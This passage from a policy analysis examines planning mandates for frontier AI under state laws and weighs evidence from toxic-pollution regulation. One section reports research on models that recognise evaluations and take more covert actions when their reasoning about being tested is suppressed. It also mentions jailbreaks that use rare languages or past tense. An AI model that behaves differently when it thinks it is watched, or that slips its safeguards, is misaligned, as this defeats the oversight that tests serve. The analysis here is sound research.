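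The agencies would have to publish the scale within six months, which seems optimistic. Officials can classify a known germ by how it spreads and what it does to people, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure the danger of an AI model. This difficulty is the strongest part of the case for planning mandates. The proposal would test the levels against real incidents, but that is only a partial answer because incidents only help with dangers that have already appeared.

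Support for firmer powers extends beyond campaigners. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), by British MPs from three parties, lists ten gaps in the control of AI. The first is a definition of harms and acceptable risks, and others include the power to stop a dangerous system and liability for harm. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) has assessed a proposed ballot initiative that would create an independent commission to regulate frontier AI companies.

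Liability would not require anyone to define a safe model in advance, because a court would judge the developer's conduct after the harm. It would also give the developer a reason to look for risks that no official had thought of. But it may deter too little if a catastrophe would cost more than the developer could pay.

Advocates of binding limits concede that they still need the companies. The signatories of the Senate letter call developers' voluntary commitments to transparency a step forward, and the federal examiners would be checking safeguards that the developers had built. Binding limits would also be hard to pass. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes. Wiblin thinks narrower measures may pass, such as mandatory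 incident reporting. He also raises the possibility of a law requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft before they train more powerful models. That would be a binding limit, but companies already have an interest in protecting their weights.

### The law should stay narrow, or leave the matter to industry

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, likes SB 53 because it requires little. The foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that there are no agreed standards for dangerous AI behaviour, so legislators who imposed technical requirements now would be regulating hypothetical harms. It says disclosure and incident reports give the state information to write better rules later, while leaving developers free to experiment. *Trust but Verify* makes a similar argument, but the Reason Foundation is much warier of what might come next.

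It also worries that the reports will become a formality. The quarterly summaries of internal risk, for example, will be little use unless the Office of Emergency Services analyses them. Another worry is the fixed computing threshold. The Reason Foundation estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance often halves every 16 months. At that rate, in four years a developer could match a model at today's threshold of 10²⁶ operations with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. The law would miss the new model and still cover older, less efficient ones.

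The commentary's warning of a confusing patchwork of state laws is out of date now that New York and Illinois have followed California's template. By the commentary's own standard of demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks, there is now a case for rules on at least some kinds of loss of control, because AI agents broke into real computer systems in the past year. The Reason Foundation concedes that legislators may turn to heavier regulation if the reports become routine filings.

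Others would rely on self-regulation. The Trump administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards led by industry, according to *United States*, Tam's summary of the emerging rules. Its main effort is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

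Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly also plan their own standards authority. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted testing that could adapt as models improve.

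This approach is attractive because people who understand the models would write the tests and could revise them without waiting for a legislature. A joint body could also hold rivals to the same standard at the same time, which no single developer's plan can do. That would answer the race argument if the developers stayed in. However, FINRA has a federal regulator above it, and brokers that deal with the public generally have to join. Members of a purely voluntary body could leave once the rules became expensive enough to make leaving worthwhile. The accord also provides for an external auditor, which implies that internal controls need someone to check them.

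### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions on which experience with older planning mandates may help:

- Do the conditions in the 2003 theory hold for frontier AI? Coglianese and Crum assume that developers know more than officials and that the harms are hard to measure. A government hazard scale would require officials to know a good deal and to measure it.
- Does it matter that there are only a handful of developers? No agency can write a separate rule for each of thousands of chemical sites, but it might manage five AI companies. Federal examiners working inside each developer are only practical because there are so few.
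- Does safety planning pay the firm? If developers would gladly adopt most of what they find, a duty to plan could achieve a lot by itself. The race argument implies that they will resist the measures that matter most.
- Does it add anything to write voluntary promises into law? The major developers had safety frameworks before SB 53. A legal duty might stop them from abandoning those frameworks, or it might mostly produce more filings.
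- Are security plans a better precedent than pollution plans? Coglianese and Crum cite chemical site security alongside toxic waste and food safety. Supporters of hazard levels look to nuclear materials and dangerous germs, where the government decides how much protection is enough.
- Can a state enforce a plan that the developer wrote and can rewrite? California's advisers want baseline standards partly because a vague or weak plan is easy to obey.
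- Who is able to judge a plan? Officials may lack the expertise, and the evaluators who have it sign contracts with the companies whose models they test.

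## What planning mandates achieved elsewhere, and when such findings carry over

The best evidence that planning mandates change what firms do comes from toxic pollution. During the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring manufacturers to study how they used toxic chemicals and to plan how to use or release less of them. Researchers could compare these states with those that had no such requirement. It is much less clear how far the results apply to other industries.

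### Fourteen states and 31,000 plants

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which US facilities report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release each year. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time to see whether those with a planning duty had larger changes in total releases, did more to prevent pollution, or reported fewer toxic chemicals than those without one.

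A comparison group is essential because releases may fall for reasons other than the mandate. Suppose a plant in a state with a mandate cuts its releases from 200,000 pounds to 150,000, while a similar plant in a state without one goes from 200,000 to 170,000. The mandate then accounts for only 20,000 pounds of the first plant's 50,000-pound cut. Without this correction, programmes often look more effective than they are. More than 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary programme that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1998, and they showed clear improvements on a 1992 baseline. But Coglianese and Nash report that many of those improvements came before the programme existed. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) raise the same doubt about other voluntary programmes, where firms may have been going to make the reductions anyway.

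Bennear found that plants required to plan cut their total releases by more than other plants. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, changing the production process so that it uses or wastes less toxic material. In a companion chapter that Coglianese and Nash summarise, she put the difference in releases at nearly 60,000 pounds per plant.

Bennear presented this work at a Harvard conference where some participants doubted that compulsory planning could do much. They thought managers' commitment mattered more than their procedures, and one consultant said companies pressed into adopting a management system got less out of it than companies that wanted one. Bennear's result counts against the more pessimistic versions of this view, because the plants in her study had to plan.

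Her comparison depends on plants in the two groups of states having had similar trends in releases before the mandates. If the 14 states had greener firms, or voters who put more pressure on polluters, releases there might have fallen faster even without a planning law. Following the same plants over time accounts for constant differences between them, such as size or location, but not for differences in trend.

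The result also measures releases by weight, so a pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen. A plant could cut its total substantially by reducing the chemical it releases most and leaving the most dangerous one alone. And a fall in releases does not show that the planning was worth its cost.

Sources differ on how long such effects last. The National Academies, citing Bennear's study and two others, warn that the effects may be hard to sustain. Managers start to think about problems they had ignored and fix the easy ones, after which planning becomes a paperwork exercise for at least some firms. Several participants at the Harvard conference instead expected the largest gains to come late, because a plant that learns of a better process may not adopt it until it next redesigns a product line. Both could happen at the same plant, with quick repairs in the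 first year or two and a new process much later.

If the gap between the two groups of states closed after some years, that could be because the other plants had caught up, perhaps by copying the regulated ones. It would not show that the regulated plants had gone back to their old habits.

### Help, fees and penalties

Many states tried gentler methods in the same period. Some sent engineers to advise plants, ran seminars or gave grants. Others charged plants a fee for filing their release reports, or penalised them for not reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011) divides these programmes into those that reduce the cost of preventing pollution and those that help regulators monitor it. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) is a later version of the same study, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

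Bui and Kapon followed 6,486 manufacturing plants from 1988 to 2003. They estimate that state programmes cut a plant's yearly releases by 11% to 15% on average. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis with false adoption dates a year or more before the real ones, which makes it less likely that the programmes merely coincided with an existing decline.

The average combines states with very different results. Releases fell by roughly a quarter in states that acted before the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, but Bui and Kapon found no statistically significant effect from the state's own programme in those that acted after 1990. They think this is because information had already spread. Plants released less when more plants in their industry elsewhere in the country had access to advice or seminars, and being in the same industry mattered more than being in a neighbouring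 state.

If knowledge spreads like this, Bennear may have underestimated the effect of planning mandates. A plant in a state without a mandate could have learned a cheaper process from a regulated competitor and cut its releases, which would narrow the measured difference between regulated and unregulated plants.

The two kinds of programme had different effects:

| Programme | Change in reported releases | Which chemicals |
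|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | Down about 20% | Those not covered by the Clean Air Act |
| Filing fees | Up about 22% | All chemicals together, mostly because of those under the Clean Air Act |
| Penalties for not reporting | Down about 23% | All chemicals together, mostly because of those under the Clean Air Act |

The result for technical assistance suggests that some plants were willing to pollute less but did not know how to do so cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts that a bare duty to plan will work in this situation. But the estimate is not very stable. In Bui's earlier draft, no state programme had a significant effect on these chemicals across the whole sample, and the effect of assistance appeared only after she split the states into early and late adopters.

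The earlier draft also credits the federal act with cutting releases by 65% to 76%, which is hard to believe. Bui's measure of the act starts in 1990 for every plant in the country, so it would also pick up any other national change from that year. The later version instead measures federal grants to states and finds that an extra $100,000 in grants reduced releases by 1% to 1.5% per plant.

Neither version tests planning mandates separately. This leaves some doubt about Bennear's result, since a state that required planning may also have sent engineers to help with it, and their help may explain part of the result. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because 48 states had some kind of pollution prevention programme by May 1991, so most of the plants without a planning duty would also have had access to one.

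### When firms report on themselves

The plants reported all of these figures themselves. Bui points out that regulators can rarely check such figures, which makes it hard to tell whether a programme changed how much a plant polluted or only how much it reported.

Reported releases rose under filing fees, probably because plants changed how they reported, since a fee is unlikely to make plants pollute more. Bui suggests that plants expected officials to read their reports more closely and thought reporting too much was less likely to get them into trouble than reporting too little. Grants may also have increased reporting, but for a different reason. Reported releases rose by about 12% when a state introduced grants and fell below their starting point within four years. Bui and Kapon suggest that plants may have spent the first grants on better pollution accounting, and so found releases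 they had previously missed.

Constant errors would not matter much for Bennear's comparison. If a plant always reports 80% of its releases, a 25% cut in its true releases will also appear as a 25% cut in its reports. Errors matter more if the planning duty changes how plants count. A manager who has to trace every chemical through the factory may discover unrecorded leaks, which would raise reported releases and hide some of the benefit of planning. Or the manager may replace a cautiously high estimate with a lower one, which would look like a reduction even though nothing had changed at the plant.

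The finding on source reduction has a more obvious weakness. Plants report these activities to the same database, and a plant that has just written a plan has a list of its projects to hand, so it may report more of them than a plant that did the same things without a plan. The fall in total releases is better evidence of a physical change, because planning gives a plant a less direct reason to report fewer pounds. But it isn't proof, because planning could still affect whether a plant reports at all. Plants only have to report chemicals that they use or make above a certain quantity, so one that drops just below the threshold can disappear from the data while releasing almost as much as before.

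Bui and Kapon's finding on penalties fits this concern. Penalties for not reporting were associated with lower reported releases mainly for chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act, which regulators could more easily monitor by other means. Where officials had no independent way to check the reports, the penalties had no clear effect.

### Rare and severe harms

The evidence is much weaker for planning mandates meant to prevent disasters, mainly because disasters are rare. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion every year, and a mandate halves it. Over a decade, one would expect five explosions instead of ten, but there would be about a 7% chance of five or fewer even without the mandate. The National Academies describe a further problem with offshore oil. Many drilling contractors already followed similar British rules, so it is difficult to tell what a later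 US mandate changed. Workplace injuries are a poor substitute measure, since preventing accidents during drilling or helicopter flights may do little to prevent an explosion. The US pipeline regulator has been making its planning mandate more specific, partly because it was concerned about some operators' safety records, but this does not tell us how many failures the mandate prevented. Chemical accidents are common enough for statistical work. In research summarised by Coglianese and Nash, Paul Kleindorfer analysed nearly 2,000 of them at more than 15,000 facilities and found that economic conditions, regulation and the surrounding community all affected accident rates, but this does not isolate the effect of planning. The National Academies conclude that there is no systematic research on which types of regulation work for which problems.

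### What carrying over requires

Bennear's result is therefore the main positive finding, and whether it applies elsewhere depends on why the plants cut their releases. In her account, planning can change decisions inside the plant, for example by showing managers that they are wasting an expensive solvent, and it can lead plants and regulators to share what they know. Her result supports a similar law in another industry only if that law would work in one of these ways, and any other mechanism would need separate evidence.

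Even with the same mechanism, a policy that worked in one place may have no effect in another that lacks the conditions the mechanism needs. For example, a plan to seal leaking pipes reduces pollution only if the pipes leak, someone can find the leaks and the managers have a reason to fix them. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls such conditions support factors. They need not be part of the policy, and a study may barely mention them because every place it covers has them.

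According to the National Academies, a regulation's outcome depends on its design and on the nature of the problem, the industry and the regulator. Relevant factors include firms' incentives, the regulator's capacity and whether people understand the causes of the harm. The same law could therefore have a different result in a different industry.

Sometimes it is possible to correct for such differences. The computer scientists Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl have worked out formally when a causal finding can be moved from one population to another. In the simplest case, one sorts firms into types, finds the effect on each type in the original study, and then weights these effects by how common each type is in the new setting:

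*effect in the new setting = sum over types of (effect on that type × its share in the new setting)*

Suppose a planning mandate cuts releases by 40% at plants with cheap improvements available and does nothing at the others. If half the plants in the original states have cheap improvements, the average cut across plants will be 20%. In a new state where only one plant in ten has them, the average cut would be 4%. The law works the same way in both places, but a forecast for the new state based on the original average would be five times too high.

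The correction works only if the types capture every difference that changes the effect and the original study includes some firms of each type found in the new setting. Both conditions could plausibly hold for paint factories in another state, but the second fails for AI developers because none of Bennear's 31,000 plants resembles one. Reweighting her data therefore can't produce an estimate of how much SB 53 reduces catastrophic risk. One can only ask whether the conditions that probably helped planning work in the 14 states are also present for frontier AI.

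### The conditions behind the pollution result

At least four conditions probably mattered. Bennear's study cannot show how much each contributed, because those conditions were largely the same at plants with and without a planning duty.

**Public release data.** The Toxics Release Inventory gave managers and the public a yearly figure for releases of each chemical. Coglianese and Nash write that decision makers can use such information to reduce their firm's liabilities, and that it can lead neighbours and others to put pressure on the firm. Plants in every state had to report, so reporting alone cannot explain why plants with a planning duty did better. But planning might have achieved less without the reports, because a manager could write a plan one year and see the next year whether releases had fallen. Frontier developers publish frameworks and test results, but they have no comparable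 yearly figure for how much catastrophic risk they create.

A planning mandate alone is likely to achieve more where plants have many cheap measures left to take than where the remaining ones are expensive. Source reduction can be as simple as covering open containers of solvent or tightening loose pipe joints. Bui and Kapon's finding on technical assistance suggests that plants still had improvements like these to make, whatever had kept them from looking. Many participants at the Harvard conference thought that the largest environmental gains needed heavy capital investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that management rules by themselves could bring about either. For an AI developer, fixing a careless access rule might be as cheap as tightening a pipe joint, but delaying a profitable model for six months would be expensive.

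**An existing inspectorate.** Officials were already enforcing other environmental laws at many of these plants. Hanna and Oliva (2010) cite one study in which the threat of an EPA lawsuit affected electric utilities' emissions, and another in which the threat of inspection reduced plants' emissions. A manager writing a pollution plan would have known that inspectors might visit for another reason and notice what the plant was doing. Bui suspects that fear of stricter rules also mattered, and that voluntary programmes may have become less effective over time because few such rules arrived. It is hard to say how much any of this mattered for planning. Technical assistance worked best for chemicals outside the Clean Air Act, so plants evidently did not need close regulation of a chemical to act on good advice about it. The state offices that receive AI developers' reports have no comparable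 history of inspecting those developers.

**Repeated production.** A factory runs much the same process every day. Once an engineer finds a way to waste less solvent, the plant saves some with every batch, so even a small improvement can repay the cost of looking for it. Mistakes are also easier to learn from, because managers can soon tell from the plant's solvent purchases if a measure has failed. Some of an AI developer's work is similarly repetitive. Its staff control access to model weights every day, and its filters screen user requests constantly. But the developer only occasionally decides whether to release a much more capable model, and that model may behave differently from the one on which it tested its safeguards.

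A planning mandate might still work without one of these conditions if something else could take its place. Outside auditors could do part of an inspectorate's job, for instance, and near misses might give developers some of the feedback that factories got from their release figures. But the plants Bennear studied did not depend on these substitutes, so the case for them would need other evidence.

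## Private information and outcomes that are hard to measure

The theory in *Management-Based Regulation* favours a planning mandate when firms know more than the regulator and the harm is hard to measure. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI. But developers don't fully understand the models they are planning for, and the harm is so hard to measure that it may be impossible to tell whether planning reduces it.

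### What developers know and officials do not

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes how developers know things that outsiders do not, such as what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did in internal tests. Developers may have good reasons to withhold this information, such as protecting trade secrets, but withholding it also hides safety decisions. For example, researchers have found that removing material on biological threats from the training data can keep a model from learning about them. An official who cannot see the data cannot tell whether a developer has taken this precaution.

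The state laws bring out only part of this information.

| What the developer knows | What the state laws make it disclose |
|---|---|
| What its unreleased models can do | Little before release, apart from confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| How it uses those models internally | The same summaries, every three months or on another schedule |
| How its models did in tests | Summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model |
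| Near misses | Only certain cases in which a model deceives its developer |

The gap is probably widest for unreleased models. Bengio and colleagues say that leading companies have systems more capable than any the public can use. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues add in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that a developer may use its best system internally for a long time, partly to help build the next one, while regulators see nothing. The confidential summaries help, but the developer writes them.

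Officials would also find it hard to get the knowledge elsewhere. A chemical regulator can hire an engineer who used to run a similar plant. To check a claim about how a frontier model was trained, an outside scientist would have to train another model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues.

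### When the developer does not know either

OSHA's chemical accident rule requires a firm to work out what could go wrong in each process that uses a dangerous chemical. The firm ranks the processes by factors such as how many workers an accident could affect and whether the process has failed before, then looks for ways to reduce each hazard. Engineers can do this because they know what will happen in the reactor if a valve sticks or the cooling fails.

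AI developers have much less information to work with. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge when they train a new model, and often cannot trace why a particular input produced a particular output. They also cannot give a reliable numerical assurance that a model will avoid a specific harm. Safeguards fail in ways that are hard to predict from first principles. Researchers have bypassed them by writing in a language rare in the training data, or by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

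This is consistent with the theory, because Coglianese and Lazer assume only that firms can find out how to reduce a harm more easily than the government can. A developer may understand little about its model and still understand more than any official. Its ignorance is therefore a poor argument for detailed government rules, since officials would write them with even less knowledge. But it does limit what planning can achieve, and the result of planning depends on why the developer doesn't know.

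Sometimes a developer doesn't know about a risk because it hasn't looked for it. Coglianese and Crum think planning mandates are valuable where harms are ill-defined or hidden, because they make a firm define the harms and search for others. A developer that has never checked whether its model can help someone attack a power grid can learn a good deal by testing it.

In other cases the developer has tested its model and still can't tell whether it is dangerous. A plan can settle in advance what to do when that happens. In 2025 several developers said that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a capability threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is decent evidence that a safety framework can change what a developer does even when the developer is unsure what its model can do. However, those frameworks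 were voluntary, and each developer decided for itself how much doubt justified stronger safeguards.

A plan may also make a developer's ignorance look respectable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on engineering to warn of "paper safety", meaning documents that rubber-stamp a decision to go ahead. It criticises recent work on AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, for relying too often on the developer having tested the finished system and found no problem. The case that an aircraft is safe to fly rests on careful decisions throughout its design, as well as on flight tests. For AI, the equivalent decisions include what to leave out of the training data. The state laws require developers to describe how they review their mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use, but by then they have already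 made many of these decisions.

A company can also benefit from not knowing about a risk. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the governance system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued. AI developers can probably do this more easily than nuclear operators could, because it is harder to show what an AI developer should have known. If a developer reports under its framework that testers found no sign of a dangerous capability, readers need to know how hard the testers looked. New York's original RAISE Act would have helped, because it required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

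Developers can know who has access to a model's weights and how quickly staff respond to an alarm, but they know much less about how a new model will behave when it works for days without supervision. A planning mandate should therefore achieve more on access and emergency response than on the behaviour of new models.

### Three kinds of outcome

The claim that AI harms are hard to measure runs together three things that differ a good deal in how measurable they are.

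The laws exist to prevent **catastrophic harm**. If it happened, the victims would be easy to count, but it should be too rare to show whether a law is working.

**Precursor incidents** are events that might have led to a catastrophe, such as the theft of model weights or a break-in by AI agents like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026. Officials can count these, but only if someone reports them.

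**Capability tests** measure how well a model can do something dangerous, and **safeguard tests** measure how often people get past the protections meant to prevent it. Developers can get numbers from these tests whenever they want, but experts disagree about what the numbers mean.

Older planning mandates had better measures.

| | The harm | Precursor incidents | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic pollution** | Pounds released by each plant each year | Not needed to see the result | Not needed to see the result |
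| **Meat and poultry** | National counts of illness, hard to trace to a plant | Plants' own records of breached safety limits | Samples for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* |
| **Frontier AI** | Too rare to count | Countable, but developers have to report few of them | Plentiful, but of disputed meaning |

Pollution planning had a yearly measure close to the harm itself, the pounds of toxic chemicals released. It didn't count illnesses, but it tracked actual releases rather than predicted ones. The figures also let people check governments' claims about their own laws. Massachusetts credited its planning law with at least part of a 41% fall in firms' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999 and an 87% fall in toxic emissions. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without a comparable law also had better-than-average falls in emissions. Without emissions data from those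 states, the Massachusetts claim would have looked much stronger.

Food safety had cruder but still useful measures. The Department of Agriculture found *Salmonella* about 10% to 60% less often after HACCP began, depending on the type of meat, and illness from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Neither figure has a comparison group, so something other than HACCP may explain the declines. But HACCP's supporters would have had to explain any rise in contamination.

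Chemical accidents are more like AI risks, and the evidence on them is correspondingly thinner. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. But OSHA didn't adopt its rule until 1992, and the EPA didn't adopt one until 1996, so much of the fall may have come before either rule could have an effect.

For frontier AI, precursor incidents are probably the closest equivalent to those pounds of solvent. Coglianese and Crum suggest a compulsory central system for reporting AI incidents, and cite the anonymous system through which people can report dangerous behaviour by pilots to the US aviation regulator. A rise in reported incidents could mean that developers had become more honest or were running more agents, so officials would need a rate, such as incidents per million hours of agents' work. Some dangers may also produce few precursors. For example, a person who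 uses a model to help design a pathogen may attract no attention until people fall ill.

California's yearly incident totals may not help much, because the state defines a reportable incident so narrowly that the totals could stay close to zero. Readers could not tell whether low totals meant that developers were careful or only that the law excluded most near misses.

### Tests that models can recognise

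Most of the evidence about dangerous models comes from tests, because catastrophes are rare and there are few incident reports. These tests are becoming harder to trust because models can increasingly distinguish them from real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among each company's closed models the newest scored highest. Easy clues may explain part of these scores, because short questions and answers were more common in the tests and coding sessions were more common in real use. The study measures only whether models can spot a test when asked,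 not whether they would consider the question unprompted or behave differently as a result.

At least one experiment suggests that a model behaves differently when it reasons that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that when OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, the model took more covert actions. When they added such reasoning, it took fewer.

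Other evidence is weaker. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning raised the possibility of a test, and in 39% of the others. The gap doesn't show that recognising the test made the model behave better, because an obvious hazard could both look like a test and call for caution. *SayDo* reports no systematic influence on outcomes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness they measure.

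AI models may behave better when they are being tested, in which case the tests would understate their risks. A factory chimney that gave off less gas whenever someone sampled it would pose the same problem, and a more accurate instrument would not help. Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave worse in a test because it recognises that its actions there have no consequences. Since the error could go in either direction, adding a fixed margin to the results would not reliably correct it.

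### How would anyone know if planning worked?

Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of developers' safety frameworks uncertain. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and the report describes the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use. But most are new, companies disclose little about how they apply them, and there are no standardised outside audits. The lack of incident reporting makes it hard to say how far developers' practices reduce risk, or even how consistently developers follow them, though none of these gaps is evidence that the frameworks fail. The report came out in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, and says it is too early to assess the new legal requirements in detail.

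More time will answer only some of these questions. Audits can show whether a developer follows its framework, but not whether following it makes a catastrophe less likely. Under the theory, planning mandates are only for harms that are hard to measure, which also makes it hard to tell whether the mandates work. If officials could easily measure catastrophic risk from AI, they would probably do better to set a limit on it. Because they can't, a planning mandate could achieve nothing for years without anyone noticing.

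Bennear's pollution study seems to avoid this difficulty because she could measure the outcome, but that raises the question of why the states didn't just limit releases. One reason may be that enforcement needs better data than research does. To fine a plant for releasing too much, a regulator needs a figure for that plant that it can defend if challenged, and regulators could rarely check what plants reported. A researcher estimating a law's average effect can tolerate many errors in individual plants' figures, as long as the law doesn't cause them. Catastrophic AI risk cannot yet be measured well enough for either purpose, and errors would not average out across so few developers.

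So the best evidence for planning mandates comes from a harm that was easier to measure than the harms for which mandates are, in theory, most suitable. That is a reason to give the evidence less weight when judging AI laws. It is also a reason to watch how officials judge these laws, because they can most easily count published frameworks and reports filed on time. A developer could publish every required framework and file every report on time while the risk stayed the same or grew.

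### Partial performance standards

Governments can set standards for whatever they can measure and leave the rest to planning. The Department of Agriculture did this when it added limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli* to HACCP. Coglianese and Lazer report that these limits were considered inadequate as the main safeguard, because laboratories can test only a few samples and some meat has to ship before the results arrive. The limits still let the department check the meat as well as the plan. AI tests have other flaws, but a developer can wait for the results before releasing a model.

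*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how such standards might work. The first step is to decide how much risk is tolerable, for example a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The next is to choose a measurable sign of danger, such as success at certain hacking tasks, and a measurable sign of protection, such as how well safeguards resist attack. Once the model passes a threshold for danger, its safeguards have to reach a matching threshold for protection. Fixing any two of the three quantities (tolerable risk, danger and protection) determines the third.

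A simplified version shows where the difficulty lies. Let *R* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a model without safeguards, *T* the tolerable chance and *s* the share of the risk that safeguards remove. The requirement is then

*R × (1 − s) ≤ T*, or equivalently *s ≥ 1 − T/R*

If *R* is 2% and *T* is 0.1%, safeguards have to remove at least 95% of the risk. But if the true value of *R* is 10%, they have to remove at least 99%, and a developer that stopped at 95% would leave five times the tolerable risk.

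No test measures *R* directly. Campos and colleagues would estimate it by breaking the path to a catastrophe into steps and asking panels of experts what a given test score implies for each step. This is better than having no estimate, but the experts could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

Setting *T* is a public decision, and Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle make it. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance by early 2025. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that safety frameworks still typically lacked explicit numerical limits on risk. A few, such as xAI's, set thresholds for benchmark scores rather than for the level of risk.

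Tests can make *s* look better than it is, even though it seems easier to measure. If safeguards stop 95% of individual attempts to get dangerous help, someone who makes 20 independent attempts still has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Test results also depend on who attacks the safeguards, how many rounds they get and what tools the model can use.

A state could set useful standards without knowing *R* or choosing *T*. It might require a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons to withstand a fixed number of hours of attack by outside experts. Passing would not prove the model safe, but the requirement would stop developers from choosing easy tests. Security tests are probably the best place to begin, because a model's ability to recognise a test does not affect whether a thief can copy its weights. Tests of how a model behaves without apparent oversight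 would be the least reliable.

Coglianese and Crum think performance tests suit narrow systems, such as AI-assisted brakes, better than general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system. Both are reasons not to make tests the whole of the law. They are weaker objections to using tests as a minimum standard, as long as the developer still has to plan for what the tests miss. Somebody would also have to keep replacing the tests, since a benchmark is of little use once most models score near the top.

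Incident reports are harder to turn into standards, because a cap on incidents would give developers a reason not to look for them. A safer rule would require developers to report more near misses, including thefts of model weights that have not yet hurt anyone, and then to show what they have changed. These reports would be useful even if there were too few to analyze statistically. For example, if a developer claims in its framework that agents cannot leave their test environment, a single report of an agent leaving would disprove the claim.

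## A handful of developers instead of thousands of facilities

Because there are so few large AI developers, officials might be able to do more than require plans from them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies count as large developers under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OSHA's chemical accident rule covered more than 25,000 facilities, and Bennear's pollution study followed about 31,000 plants. Regulators could not write a separate rule for each of that many sites, but they might be able to do so for eight companies.

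### Counting the developers

The Brookings figure is only an estimate, and the same commentary seems to be wrong that no existing model had reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that put two publicly available models above it in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law. Still, other sources suggest a similar number of companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, refers to the five frontier developers with the most resources. After Illinois passed its law in July 2026, the legal news site National Law Review wrote that it probably covered only a handful of developers.

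New York may soon have an official list of large developers. They must register through a state portal, which is already open, by 1 January 2027, and they include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The list could include more than eight developers. The act applies to frontier models that operate even partly in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a foreign conglomerate could become a large frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold.

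The number of models will probably grow faster than the number of companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 81 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% confidence interval of 45 to 148. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a fixed computing threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. The state laws reduce this problem with a $500 million revenue test, which exempts smaller developers from writing a framework.

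*Certified Safe* (2024), which argues that governments should approve frontier models before developers may use them, predicts that cost will keep the industry small. It cites a projection that training a single frontier model could cost $10 billion by 2032. That is a good reason to expect few companies at the frontier, but a weaker reason to expect few above a fixed threshold, because reaching the same threshold gets cheaper as chips improve.

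### Variety across firms and variety over time

In Coglianese and Lazer's theory, variety among companies matters because it makes rules expensive for the government to write. They also accept that some problems justify a large public investment in finding the right technical answer. Such an investment looks more reasonable with only eight developers, because a regulator would never need more than eight sets of conditions at a time, however different the companies are.

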